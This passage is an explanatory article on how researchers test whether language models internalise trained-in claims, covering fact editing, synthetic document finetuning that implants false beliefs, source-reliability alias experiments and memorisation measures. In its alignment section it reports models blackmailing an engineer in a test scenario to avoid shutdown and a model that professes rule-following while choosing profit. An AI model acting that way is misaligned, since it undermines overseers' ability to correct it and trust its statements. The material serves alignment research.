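# Measuring Whether a Language Model Has Internalised a Claim

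## What does it mean for a model to internalise a claim?

A language model has internalised a claim if training has led it to treat the claim as true when answering related questions and doing related tasks. A claim is any statement that can be true or false. Internalising differs from memorising, which means being able to reproduce a training text, whether or not the model uses its content. It also differs from in-context use, where a model relies on a claim only because it is in the prompt. Researchers have built many tests for internalisation, which examine either the model's behaviour or its internal activity, but they have not agreed on a formal definition.

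### Weights and prompts

A language model continues text, one small piece at a time. Apart from chance, its output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every user. The prompt is the text the model receives in a particular conversation. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Information in the prompt is gone when the conversation ends, while information in the weights is available in every conversation, even if nobody mentions it.

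Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a vast body of ordinary text well. The model gains most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. In finetuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often sample conversations that teach it to answer as an assistant. Some developers add a stage in between, called midtraining, in which they train the model on more documents like those used in pretraining. Facts from these documents can change the model's behaviour in a conversation that never refers to them, which researchers at Anthropic describe as a form of out-of-context reasoning.

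Experiments support the idea that a model's weights hold individual facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. They added random noise to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer, then restored single internal states from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought it back. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

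Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite a fact at that spot. They treated one weight matrix as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector for what the model recalls about it (the value). For a subject's key k*, they chose a value v* that would produce a false answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then computed a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk* = v*, while changing the table's other entries as little as possible.

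### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

A model can come to produce the claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in at least four ways, and they warrant very different conclusions.

A model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may simply have completed a sentence. Meng and colleagues use this kind of completion as their basic test of a stored fact. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, and check whether the model's continuation matches the object. A match shows that the model links those words to that ending. A model trained on the sentence often enough could pass this test without being able to do anything else with the claim.

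A model may also repeat a claim only because it was in the prompt. Its weights haven't changed, so if the prompt puts the Eiffel Tower in another city and the user deletes that line, the model will again say the tower is in Paris. Models often mention the source when they repeat a claim this way. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Before that training, when the model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. They score an answer containing words such as "the provided facts say" as a failure to internalise, however closely it follows the fact.

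A model that states the claim when asked is a stronger case. For example, a user asks "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the model answers that it is in Rome. The prompt doesn't mention Rome, so the information must come from the weights, and the model can produce it even though the wording has changed. But the question asks for exactly what the training text supplied, so rote memorisation could be enough to answer it.

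Finally, a user in Berlin asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower, and the model gives directions to Rome. The user didn't ask where the tower is, so the model had to supply the location itself and use it to answer. Most researchers mean this behaviour when they speak of internalising a claim.

Meng and colleagues write on their project's web page that "knowing differs from saying", and they name two marks of knowledge. The first is generalisation, meaning that the model should apply the new fact across wordings and contexts. The second is specificity, meaning that an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should not move every other tourist attraction there as well. Their edited model placed the tower in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when prompted about nearby sights. When they instead edited the attention mechanism, at a later point in the computation,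 the model did fairly well on the target sentence but failed completely on paraphrases. An edit can therefore teach a model a false sentence without the change carrying over to new wordings, and the completion test alone would hardly detect the difference.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a later investigation that worked mostly with the small model GPT-2, found that an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome took hold only when the words "Eiffel Tower" appeared in the prompt. When the prompt was about Rome and didn't name the tower, the model talked about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, it still placed the tower there. Edits about people had similar results. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model answered English if the prompt used her name, but French if the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. A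 person who learned that the tower had moved would update all the related facts at once, but in the edited model these facts were separate and only one had changed. Whether the model "treats the claim as true" therefore depends on which related questions someone asks.

### An informal definition and its working substitutes

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that best fits the Berlin traveller. It informally defines internalising as when "the model treats the content of an example as true when answering related questions". The paper also uses the Eiffel Tower as its example, and would judge the claim about Rome to be internalised "to a greater extent" if the model, asked how to get to the tower, suggested travelling to Rome rather than Paris. This wording makes internalisation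 a matter of degree, which the patchy results of the Rome edit also support.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured internalisation by giving famous people made-up names and scoring the model's answers to questions about them. But they list among their limitations that "we do not formally define it", and add that this makes internalisation hard to study as a more general phenomenon. A definition based on related questions leaves open which questions count as related, how many of them the model must get right, and what to conclude about a model that sends the traveller to Rome and then recommends a restaurant on the Seine.

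For now, researchers use operational definitions, which define a concept by the test that measures it. The most developed is belief depth, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define in *Believe It or Not* as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They break this into generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model represents the claim internally as it represents true statements).

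This work and most later work use three tools. Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, for instance that the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. Because the tests yield thousands of free-form answers, researchers usually have a second language model grade them, deciding whether each answer fits the false claim or the true one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true.

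An operational definition lets researchers compare different ways of putting a claim into a model. Slocum and colleagues used a fixed set of tests to compare false claims given in the prompt with the same claims trained in through SDF. Both shaped the model's estimates on indirect questions, but the prompted models gave the claims up much more readily when challenged. Asking in general terms whether the models "really" believed the claims could not have established this difference.

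A drawback of defining internalisation by a test is that any model that passes counts, even one that was told to pretend. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* applies four measures of belief from earlier work on SDF, a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, to a false claim about honey going bad. A model finetuned on 10,000 documents scored well above the unmodified model. But the unmodified model scored 100% on all four measures when a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. Few people would want to call that belief, and the post treats the result as a false positive for the measures.

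A smaller problem is that a test loses value once it becomes a training target. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without naming the prompt as its source, and they concede that this could teach the model not to mention the source without changing how much it believes the fact. Another is that figures from different papers can't be compared directly, even when they have the same name. Slocum and colleagues exclude answers that the grading model labels ambiguous, while Sutradhar and Roger compute their belief rate over every question asked and count an answer that cites the prompt as a failure. The same belief rate of 60% can therefore describe quite different models in the two papers.

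This literature uses "belief" functionally, to name a state by what it does. When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact, they mean "that it behaves as if it does", which implies nothing about consciousness. A belief in this sense need not be a single item stored somewhere in the model. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, which may conflict, rather than crisp beliefs that one could look up. The same difficulty arises with beliefs that researchers did not implant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that the methods for checking whether SDF has worked are essentially the ones anybody would use to check whether an ordinary model holds a particular belief.

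### What depends on the answer

Researchers who implant falsehoods in a model for an experiment need to know whether the model has internalised them. So do developers who try to teach a model something they want to be true.

The experiments come from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A model that notices it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. One remedy is to make it falsely believe that nobody is testing it. Researchers also implant beliefs to build model organisms, which are models given a deliberate flaw or a known peculiarity so that it can be studied. They also do it to set up honeypots, which are situations that tempt a misaligned model into revealing its misalignment, and to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for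 AIs* suggests that a model that believes something false and then lies about it would be a useful test case for lie detectors.

All of this fails if the model is only playing along. If it takes the statement in its prompt as a cue to play a role, and so acts as if it were unobserved, its behaviour shows only how it plays that role. Sutradhar and Roger met this problem when they used their method to tell small models things about the models' own situation. The results were not clearly better than those from an ordinary system prompt, and they declined to claim that the models believed these facts, because behaviour alone could not distinguish believing from playing along.

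The other line of work concerns a model's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself produces training data to help it learn and understand the text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic added SDF on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, to the training of its released models. A key risk, they write, is that a model may "memorize the constitution without internalizing it", so that it recites the text perfectly but acts on none of it.

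To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models that had read different amounts and mixtures of these documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values, and behaved better in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the best case, the training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content", and "somewhat" seems right. Recall and conduct improved together, but better documents could have improved each of them separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

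A model can describe a trait or rule without reliably acting on it. A Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and found that early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The team midtrained a model on 190 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Repeating the finetuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recalled the charter's clauses about as well as before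 and said it preferred following rules to making a profit.

That model had certainly retained the claims about what the charter contains. When asked, it also affirmed the claim that it puts rules before profit, but it contradicted that claim when choosing a ship. It therefore counts as having internalised the charter if only answers to related questions matter, as in the informal definition of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but not if related tasks matter too.

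## How do experiments with made-up names measure internalisation?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on short texts that each linked a made-up name to a famous person. To test it on questions related to these claims, they chose ordinary biographical questions that used only the made-up names. Some of the texts carried the mark of a source that had proved reliable earlier in training, and others the mark of one that had proved unreliable. The model learned both kinds equally well as text, but it answered more questions correctly when the name came from the reliable source. They use this difference in accuracy to measure internalisation.

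They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually induce it deliberately, using algorithms that search for weights from which further training will generalise well. Here, ordinary training had a similar result without being designed to.

### Two stages of training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers from a database of notable people. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality, and replaced the person's name with an alias, a random string such as xyz. They also made the dates less precise, giving the century for years before 1900 and the decade for twentieth-century years, because an exact date can identify a person. The birth date 20 July 356 BC, for example, identifies Alexander the Great almost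 as clearly as his name does.

A definition links an alias to a name. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. One tag marks the reliable source and another the unreliable one. Both are random six-character strings, and each run of the experiment uses new ones, so the model has no reason from pretraining to prefer either.

Suppose the alias xyz stands for Cleopatra and its definition has the reliable tag. In stage 1 the model trains on this definition and, in separate texts, on five of the six questions about xyz, with answers that are true of Cleopatra ("What did xyz do? Queen"). The researchers keep the sixth question for testing. Another alias, abc, has a definition that links it to Socrates and has the unreliable tag, and the answers about abc fit somebody else, perhaps a person who lived in the UK. The model sees about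 a thousand aliases of each kind, and a definition helps it predict the answers if and only if it has the reliable tag.

In stage 2, the model trains on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Only the tags carry over from stage 1. One definition has the reliable tag and links bgn to Darwin, and another has the unreliable tag and links qwe to Curie. The researchers then ask all six questions about each alias without the tags. They count an answer about bgn as correct if it is true of Darwin, and an answer about qwe as correct if it is true of Curie. A model that had internalised the second definition would answer that qwe was a scientist, but the model in the paper's illustration answers "King".

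Several comparison groups show how well the model does with less information or with a different tag.

| Group | Share of the 4,000 people | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | 25% | Definitions, and questions whose answers fit them |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | 25% | Definitions, and questions whose answers fit somebody else |
| Stage 1, no definition | 10% | Questions that use the alias |
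| Stage 1, real names | 10% | Questions that use the real name |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | 8% | Definitions only |
| Stage 2, unreliable tag | 8% | Definitions only |
| Stage 2, never-seen tag | 8% | Definitions only |
| Unknown aliases | 6% | Nothing |

### The internalisation gap

The researchers score answers by exact match (EM), the fraction of questions for which the model's answer is the same as one of the accepted answers. The internalisation gap is a difference between two such scores after stage 2:

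gap = EM(new aliases with the reliable tag) − EM(new aliases with the unreliable tag)

Either score alone would be hard to interpret, because some of the questions have only a few plausible answers. A model that has never seen an alias can still guess the person's gender, and the group of unknown aliases does score above zero. Subtracting one score from the other largely removes this effect, because both groups have the same six types of question.

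The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an openly available model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over the stage 1 data and 10 over the stage 2 data. They repeated this with 20 random seeds, each with its own aliases, tags and division of the people into groups. The model did better on new aliases with the reliable tag. The paper plots the scores as curves with narrow 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give a number for the gap, and it describes the differences in learning as "small but significant". A second dataset, with questions about some 6,900 films, books and other creative works, also produced a gap over 30 seeds, though apparently a smaller one on questions like those in training. The model used both sources, but made somewhat more use of the reliable one.

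The results from Stage 1 are similar. Compared with aliases that had no definition, aliases with a reliable definition scored higher on the sixth question, and aliases with an unreliable definition scored slightly lower. The model had therefore absorbed the false definitions to some extent, even though they didn't help it predict the training answers.

The experiment distinguishes internalising from memorising by comparing training losses. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it, so memorised text has a low loss. In stage 2, the losses on the two kinds of definition were essentially identical. The model could predict "Curie" from the unreliable tag and qwe about as well as it could predict "Darwin" from the reliable tag and bgn. If it had memorised the reliable definitions better, their loss would have been lower.

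Training on a definition raises P(Curie | tag, qwe), the probability of the name given the tag and the alias. But the test depends on something like P(scientist | a question about qwe), which leaves out the tag and requires a fact about Curie that wasn't in the definition. The two groups differed on this second kind of probability, even though they were equal on the first. The Berlin traveller's question about the Eiffel Tower is indirect in much the same way.

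The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. The share α was the proportion of stage 1 aliases with the reliable tag whose definitions fit the answers, and also the proportion with the unreliable tag whose definitions did not. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information and the model treated them alike, but it treated them more differently as α rose. At α = 0.95 the tag's overall reliability affected the model more than the evidence about a particular definition did. The model relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one, although it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions.

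### Asking for the name directly

Biographical questions test a definition indirectly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked directly who a made-up name referred to, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" and "Who is xyz?", which had not appeared in training. Scores were lower overall than on the biographical questions, but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was much wider.

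In stage 1, the five answers about abc describe a real person other than Socrates. Although the model had trained on these five facts, its accuracy at naming that person was zero throughout.

When asked for the name, the model did better on aliases with the never-seen tag, which first appeared in stage 2, than on aliases with the reliable tag. If stage 1 had taught the model to trust the reliable source, it should have done better with the reliable tag. The researchers write that they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained a model on the data from both stages at once, it did do better with the reliable tag.

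The gap compares two tags, so it can't show whether the model came to use one source more or the other less. On the direct questions, stage 1 may have lowered the model's use of both, and of the unreliable one most. This is possibly because definitions with the reliable tag had always appeared with biographical questions and never with requests for a name, so the model learned a rather specialised use for them, but testing that guess would need a separate experiment. The result fits "the model learned to discount the unreliable source" better than "the model learned to trust the reliable source", which is a stronger statement than the direct test supports.

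### What makes the gap appear or disappear

The order of a definition matters a great deal. Of the six orders of tag, alias and name, only the two that end with the name produced a gap on the direct questions. The order alias, name, tag produced a weaker gap, and only on the biographical questions. When the alias came after the name, the model did very badly on the direct questions. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". A human reader would learn the same link from "xyz Cleopatra" as from "Cleopatra xyz". A missing gap may therefore mean only that the training text gave the alias and the name in the wrong order for the question.

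Larger models showed a larger gap, which first became noticeable among the Pythia models at 1 billion weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this because the test depends on background knowledge. If a model hasn't learned where Socrates lived, stage 1 gives it no evidence that the definition of abc is false. The larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights also showed the effect, although on the harder questions about creative works only the largest GPT-Neo did. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. According to the appendix, two-stage training on creative works produced no effect, and in single-stage training accuracy fell as training continued, which left the researchers unsure what was happening.

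A control experiment put the definitions in the prompt, directly before each question, both in stage 1 training and in the test. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, and it did the same for new aliases. This is in-context use, since the tag is in the prompt when the model answers. In the main experiment, the tag is present only while the model learns the definition, so it can affect later answers only through what the model stores in its weights.

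The effect doesn't require pretraining. The researchers trained a very small transformer from scratch on a task in which aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. Across 50 seeds, they found a weak but statistically clear gap. They also found one in an image model trained on grids of handwritten digits. In the number task, training on more than the usual 12 questions per alias pushed accuracy on new questions towards 99%, but the definitions then stopped making any difference because the questions alone gave the model enough evidence. Stage 1 can teach a model which definitions are useful only if the model has some need for them.

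### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms in detail. The first concerns gradients. The gradient of a text's loss shows how each weight would have to change to raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With θ for the weights and η for the size of the step, training on a definition changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(definition)

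and, to a first approximation, changes the loss on a question and its answer to

L(question; θ′) ≈ L(question; θ) − η ∇L(question) · ∇L(definition).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition but the answer does not change.

The hypothesis is that stage 1 makes the gradients of reliable definitions line up with those of their questions, and does so less for unreliable definitions. When stage 2 brings new definitions with the same tags, each update helps with questions to a different degree. To test this, the researchers measured the average alignment over a set of n definitions with k questions each:

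alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The measurements come from stage 1 and use stage 2 definitions that the model had not yet trained on. Alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts.

This part of the explanation seems sound, but it nearly restates the effect. If an update on a definition improves the answers to questions, then by the approximation above the gradients must point in similar directions. That doesn't explain why stage 1 aligns them. The researchers suggest a known side effect of training in small batches, which tends to lead to weights where the gradients of different examples vary little. This side effect weakens as batches grow. When the researchers increased the batch size, the gap did shrink, and it practically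 vanished when almost all the data went into each update. But accuracy fell for every group at the same time, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model learned less well. For a smaller model, the trend also showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size.

If training favours low variance between gradients, the squared distance between the gradients of a definition and its questions should be smaller for the reliable tag, but on the stage 2 definitions it was about the same or larger. The likely reason is that the gradients for the reliable tag were longer. The squared distance, ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v, increases when both vectors are scaled up, even though their directions don't change. The alignment result still holds, but the distance result weakens the case that small batches are the cause.

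### Selective retrieval and the failed probe

The second mechanism assumes that a model stores definitions in its weights and looks them up when it answers. In stage 1, it would store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learn to look up the reliable ones because only those help. In stage 2, it would store new definitions in similar places to earlier ones with the same tag, so it would still tend to look up those with the tag that marked reliable definitions in stage 1 and neglect the others.

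If the model checks the tag when it answers, its internal activity should contain some trace of the tag. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activity during questions about an alias, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. When definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes couldn't predict the tag, or even whether the alias had had a definition. When the order was alias, tag and name, they could predict the tag, probably because training on such a definition teaches the model to predict the tag from the alias. Both orders produce an internalisation gap, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on the model recalling the tag. In a later summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the selective retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". However, a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way,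 so the failure is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

They also offer a revised version, in which the model retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored and gets noise if the alias has none there. They find this plausible but can't explain why a probe would not detect the difference between a stored name and noise. Other work suggests that finetuning can change retrieval itself. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes experiments that use finetuned weights at selected positions in the text and the original weights everywhere else. Using the finetuned weights only at the first name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the performance of the fully finetuned model.

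*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025), a follow-up on training order, helps to interpret the failed probe. It used the same kind of aliases and biographical questions, but no definitions. The researchers finetuned a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on six sets of aliases, one after another. Linear probes could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases that the probes had not trained on. After some extra training, the model's own answers identified which of two stages an alias came from, with 79.8% accuracy on new aliases. When the researchers mixed all the sets from the start, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When a model had learned the sets in order, thirty further passes over shuffled data did not completely remove the signal.

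Linear probes can therefore find traces of how a model learned an alias, which makes the earlier failure more informative. But in the same paper, when every alias appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each, the probes identified a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time. Like a question's stage, a tag is a detail of a single text about an alias, so it may also leave only a faint trace. Training order can't explain the internalisation gap, because the model learns both kinds of stage 2 definition during the same stage. It could matter for implanted claims, since a model might in principle recognise a group of beliefs that it learned late. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim that models use the signal without being trained to.

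In a simpler description of the whole effect, the model learns that one tag means "this is true" and the other means "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the model infers a source's reliability from how well the source's statements fit the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the simpler description insightful but insufficient. A model that knew what the tags meant could use them when they appeared in a prompt, but stage 2 does not reward it for learning differently from the two kinds of definition. When the researchers skipped stage 1 and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model did better with the "is" statements on direct questions, but not on questions such as where a person lived.

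### From random tags to real sources

Direct replications of the alias experiment by other groups are hard to find, but several teams have tested related ideas with more natural sources. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently, and for 40 of the chatbots the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two. The researchers then tested which description the model gave for the other 20. It gave the TechNews description in 98% of cases when the unattributed descriptions had always matched TechNews, 92% when three quarters of them had, and 60% when they were split evenly between the outlets.

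These differences are large, and they concern direct contradictions about the same subject, but the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model would itself behave the way the more reliable source said the chatbot behaves, their early results were inconclusive. A source's record of reliability may affect how a model describes a subject more than how the model behaves.

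Results with realistic documents give more reason for caution. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite their synthetic documents with more or fewer signs of credibility. This made little difference to how well the model trained on them learned the implanted claim, although replacing technical language with everyday language did lower some scores. Their experiment had no equivalent of stage 1, where one kind of document is right and another wrong, so the model would have had to rely on standards of credibility learned in pretraining. All the documents also supported the same claim. The result doesn't contradict the alias experiments, but it suggests that the effect could be slight in other settings.

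*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting a document's web address in front of its text can speed up pretraining by as much as 33%. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a noticeable benefit only from detailed labels, such as full addresses or fine-grained quality scores. Both papers measure general performance, so they don't show whether labels make the model more likely to treat claims from better sources as true.

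### What the gap takes for granted

A wrong answer may mean that the model has internalised the claim less, or that it can't retrieve the claim from that particular question. Reading the gap as a difference in internalisation assumes the first explanation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show how large the effect of retrieval can be. They trained two copies of a small Pythia model on the same 1,000 invented capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Earlier, the first copy had seen other capitals in five different forms, while the second had seen them only as statements. Both could complete the familiar sentence for more than 99% of the new capitals. For the unfamiliar prompt "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right. Replacing a single internal state in the second copy just before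 the answer raised its accuracy from 0% to 96.3%.

The alias experiment avoids the simplest form of this problem because it uses the same questions for both tags. But in stage 1 the model had useful practice in getting from questions to definitions only with the reliable tag. It may have learned to retrieve one kind of definition without learning anything that could be called trust. Jang and colleagues found that earlier practice with other request forms helped considerably even when every capital in it was wrong, so this kind of learning doesn't require true examples. They did not use tags or sources, so applying their result to the alias experiment is conjecture. If it does apply, the model could retrieve definitions selectively without remembering any tag.

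The gap is also an average over hundreds of aliases. It can show that a model makes more use of one group of claims than another, but not whether the model has internalised a particular claim, such as that qwe is Curie. And because the aliases are meaningless strings, the experiments don't test claims that conflict with what the model has already learned, such as a claim that cakes are baked at 450°F, which contradicts the recipes in the pretraining data.

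## When does a memorised claim become usable knowledge?

A model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. In controlled experiments, a memorised claim becomes usable mainly when the training texts state it in varied ways. Even then, a model that answers direct questions about the claim often fails when it has to combine the claim with another fact.

### Three measures of memorisation

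Verbatim extraction tests whether a model can continue a training text word for word. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) prompted 20 models with 32-token passages from their own training data and counted a text as memorised if the next 32 tokens the model produced all matched the original. Larger models in a family memorised more, but rates differed by up to 100 times between families. StarCoder, which is trained on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but had a lower rate at the same sizes.

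Reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can write "cat" a thousand times on request, or give the answer to a sum it has never seen. When they trained models on a large enough set of texts without duplicates, the models reproduced training texts about as often as texts they had never seen. A reproduction test also misses claims that a model learned from many different wordings but can't recite in any of them.

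Counterfactual memorisation deals with the first problem by comparing models that trained on a text with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S].

S is a random subset of the training texts, A(S) is a model trained on that subset, and M is the model's performance on x, measured as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E is the average over many such models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, with each model trained on its own random quarter of the texts. An old news item in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student 0.28, and a stock-market notice with many near-duplicates 0.04.

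The notice scored low because models trained without one copy were still trained on others. A sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France would score close to zero for the same reason, although few claims are more thoroughly internalised. Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which measures how training on one text changes performance on another. If the second text were a question about the claim, this measure would come much closer to capturing internalisation, but it would still require training hundreds of models.

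Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits and separate it from generalisation. They compare the model under study, θ̂, with a reference model θ that stands for the general patterns in the data. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that θ̂ saves in describing a text when θ is already available:

mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

H is the length of the shortest possible description. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they estimate it from the probabilities that the models assign to the text, which gives

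mem(x) ≈ max(0, log₂ p(x | θ̂) − log₂ p(x | θ)).

If a reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the model under study gives it 2⁻²⁰, the model under study has memorised 30 bits of it. On random strings, which offer nothing to generalise from, small GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per weight, so the figure depends on the model and the training.

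"Generalisation" in this sense means knowing what texts of a certain kind usually look like, which is different from being able to use a claim. No general pattern predicts where an invented person was born, so the birthplace counts as unintended memorisation whether a model can only recite it or can also use it to plan a trip. The three measures score only how well a model predicts the training text, so they cannot distinguish these two cases and do not measure internalisation.

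### From recall to use

Suppose researchers finetune a model on documents saying that Odalys Venn, a fictional lighthouse designer, was born in Tromsø, Norway. They then collect 100 answers to each of five prompts. The scores below are also made up, but they follow a pattern common in real experiments.

| Test | Prompt | Answer that fits the claim | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | "The lighthouse designer Odalys Venn was born in" | Tromsø | 99% |
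| Paraphrase | "Which city does Odalys Venn come from?" | Tromsø | 85% |
| Reversed relation | "Which lighthouse designer was born in Tromsø?" | Odalys Venn | 3% |
| Two-step inference | "What is the currency of the country where Odalys Venn was born?" | Norwegian krone | 15% |
| Task | "Plan a December weekend in Odalys Venn's home town." | A trip to Tromsø, with little daylight | 40% |

A model could pass the first test by reciting the memorised claim. To answer the currency question, it has to recall Tromsø on its own and connect it to something it learned in pretraining. The researchers should also give the model the same prompts before finetuning, because it might guess the krone from a Norwegian-sounding name.

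The tests are only roughly in order of difficulty. This model does better at planning the trip than at naming the currency, perhaps because a travel plan begins by naming the town, and the rest of the plan can build on that name. To answer the currency question in one word, the model must identify Tromsø without writing it down. Researchers who implant claims also use numerical estimates and more elaborate tasks to test how deeply a model believes those claims.

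### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much results on the first two tests can differ. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, finetuned the models on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The finetuning taught the models the form of the questions without revealing any of the test answers.

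With one biography per person, the models predicted the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came directly after the name. Larger models and more than a thousand passes over the data did not help. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%.

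Allen-Zhu and Li then applied almost linear probes to the model at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding text, such as the birth date and the university. A question supplies only the person's name, which was not enough. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer right after the person's name.

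Giving some of the people varied biographies also improved answers about others who had only one, so variety seems to teach a model a better way to store facts in general. Mixing questions about half of the people into training from the beginning had a similar effect, and raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with a single biography each. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' later finding that earlier practice with other forms of request makes new facts easier to retrieve.

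### The reversal curse

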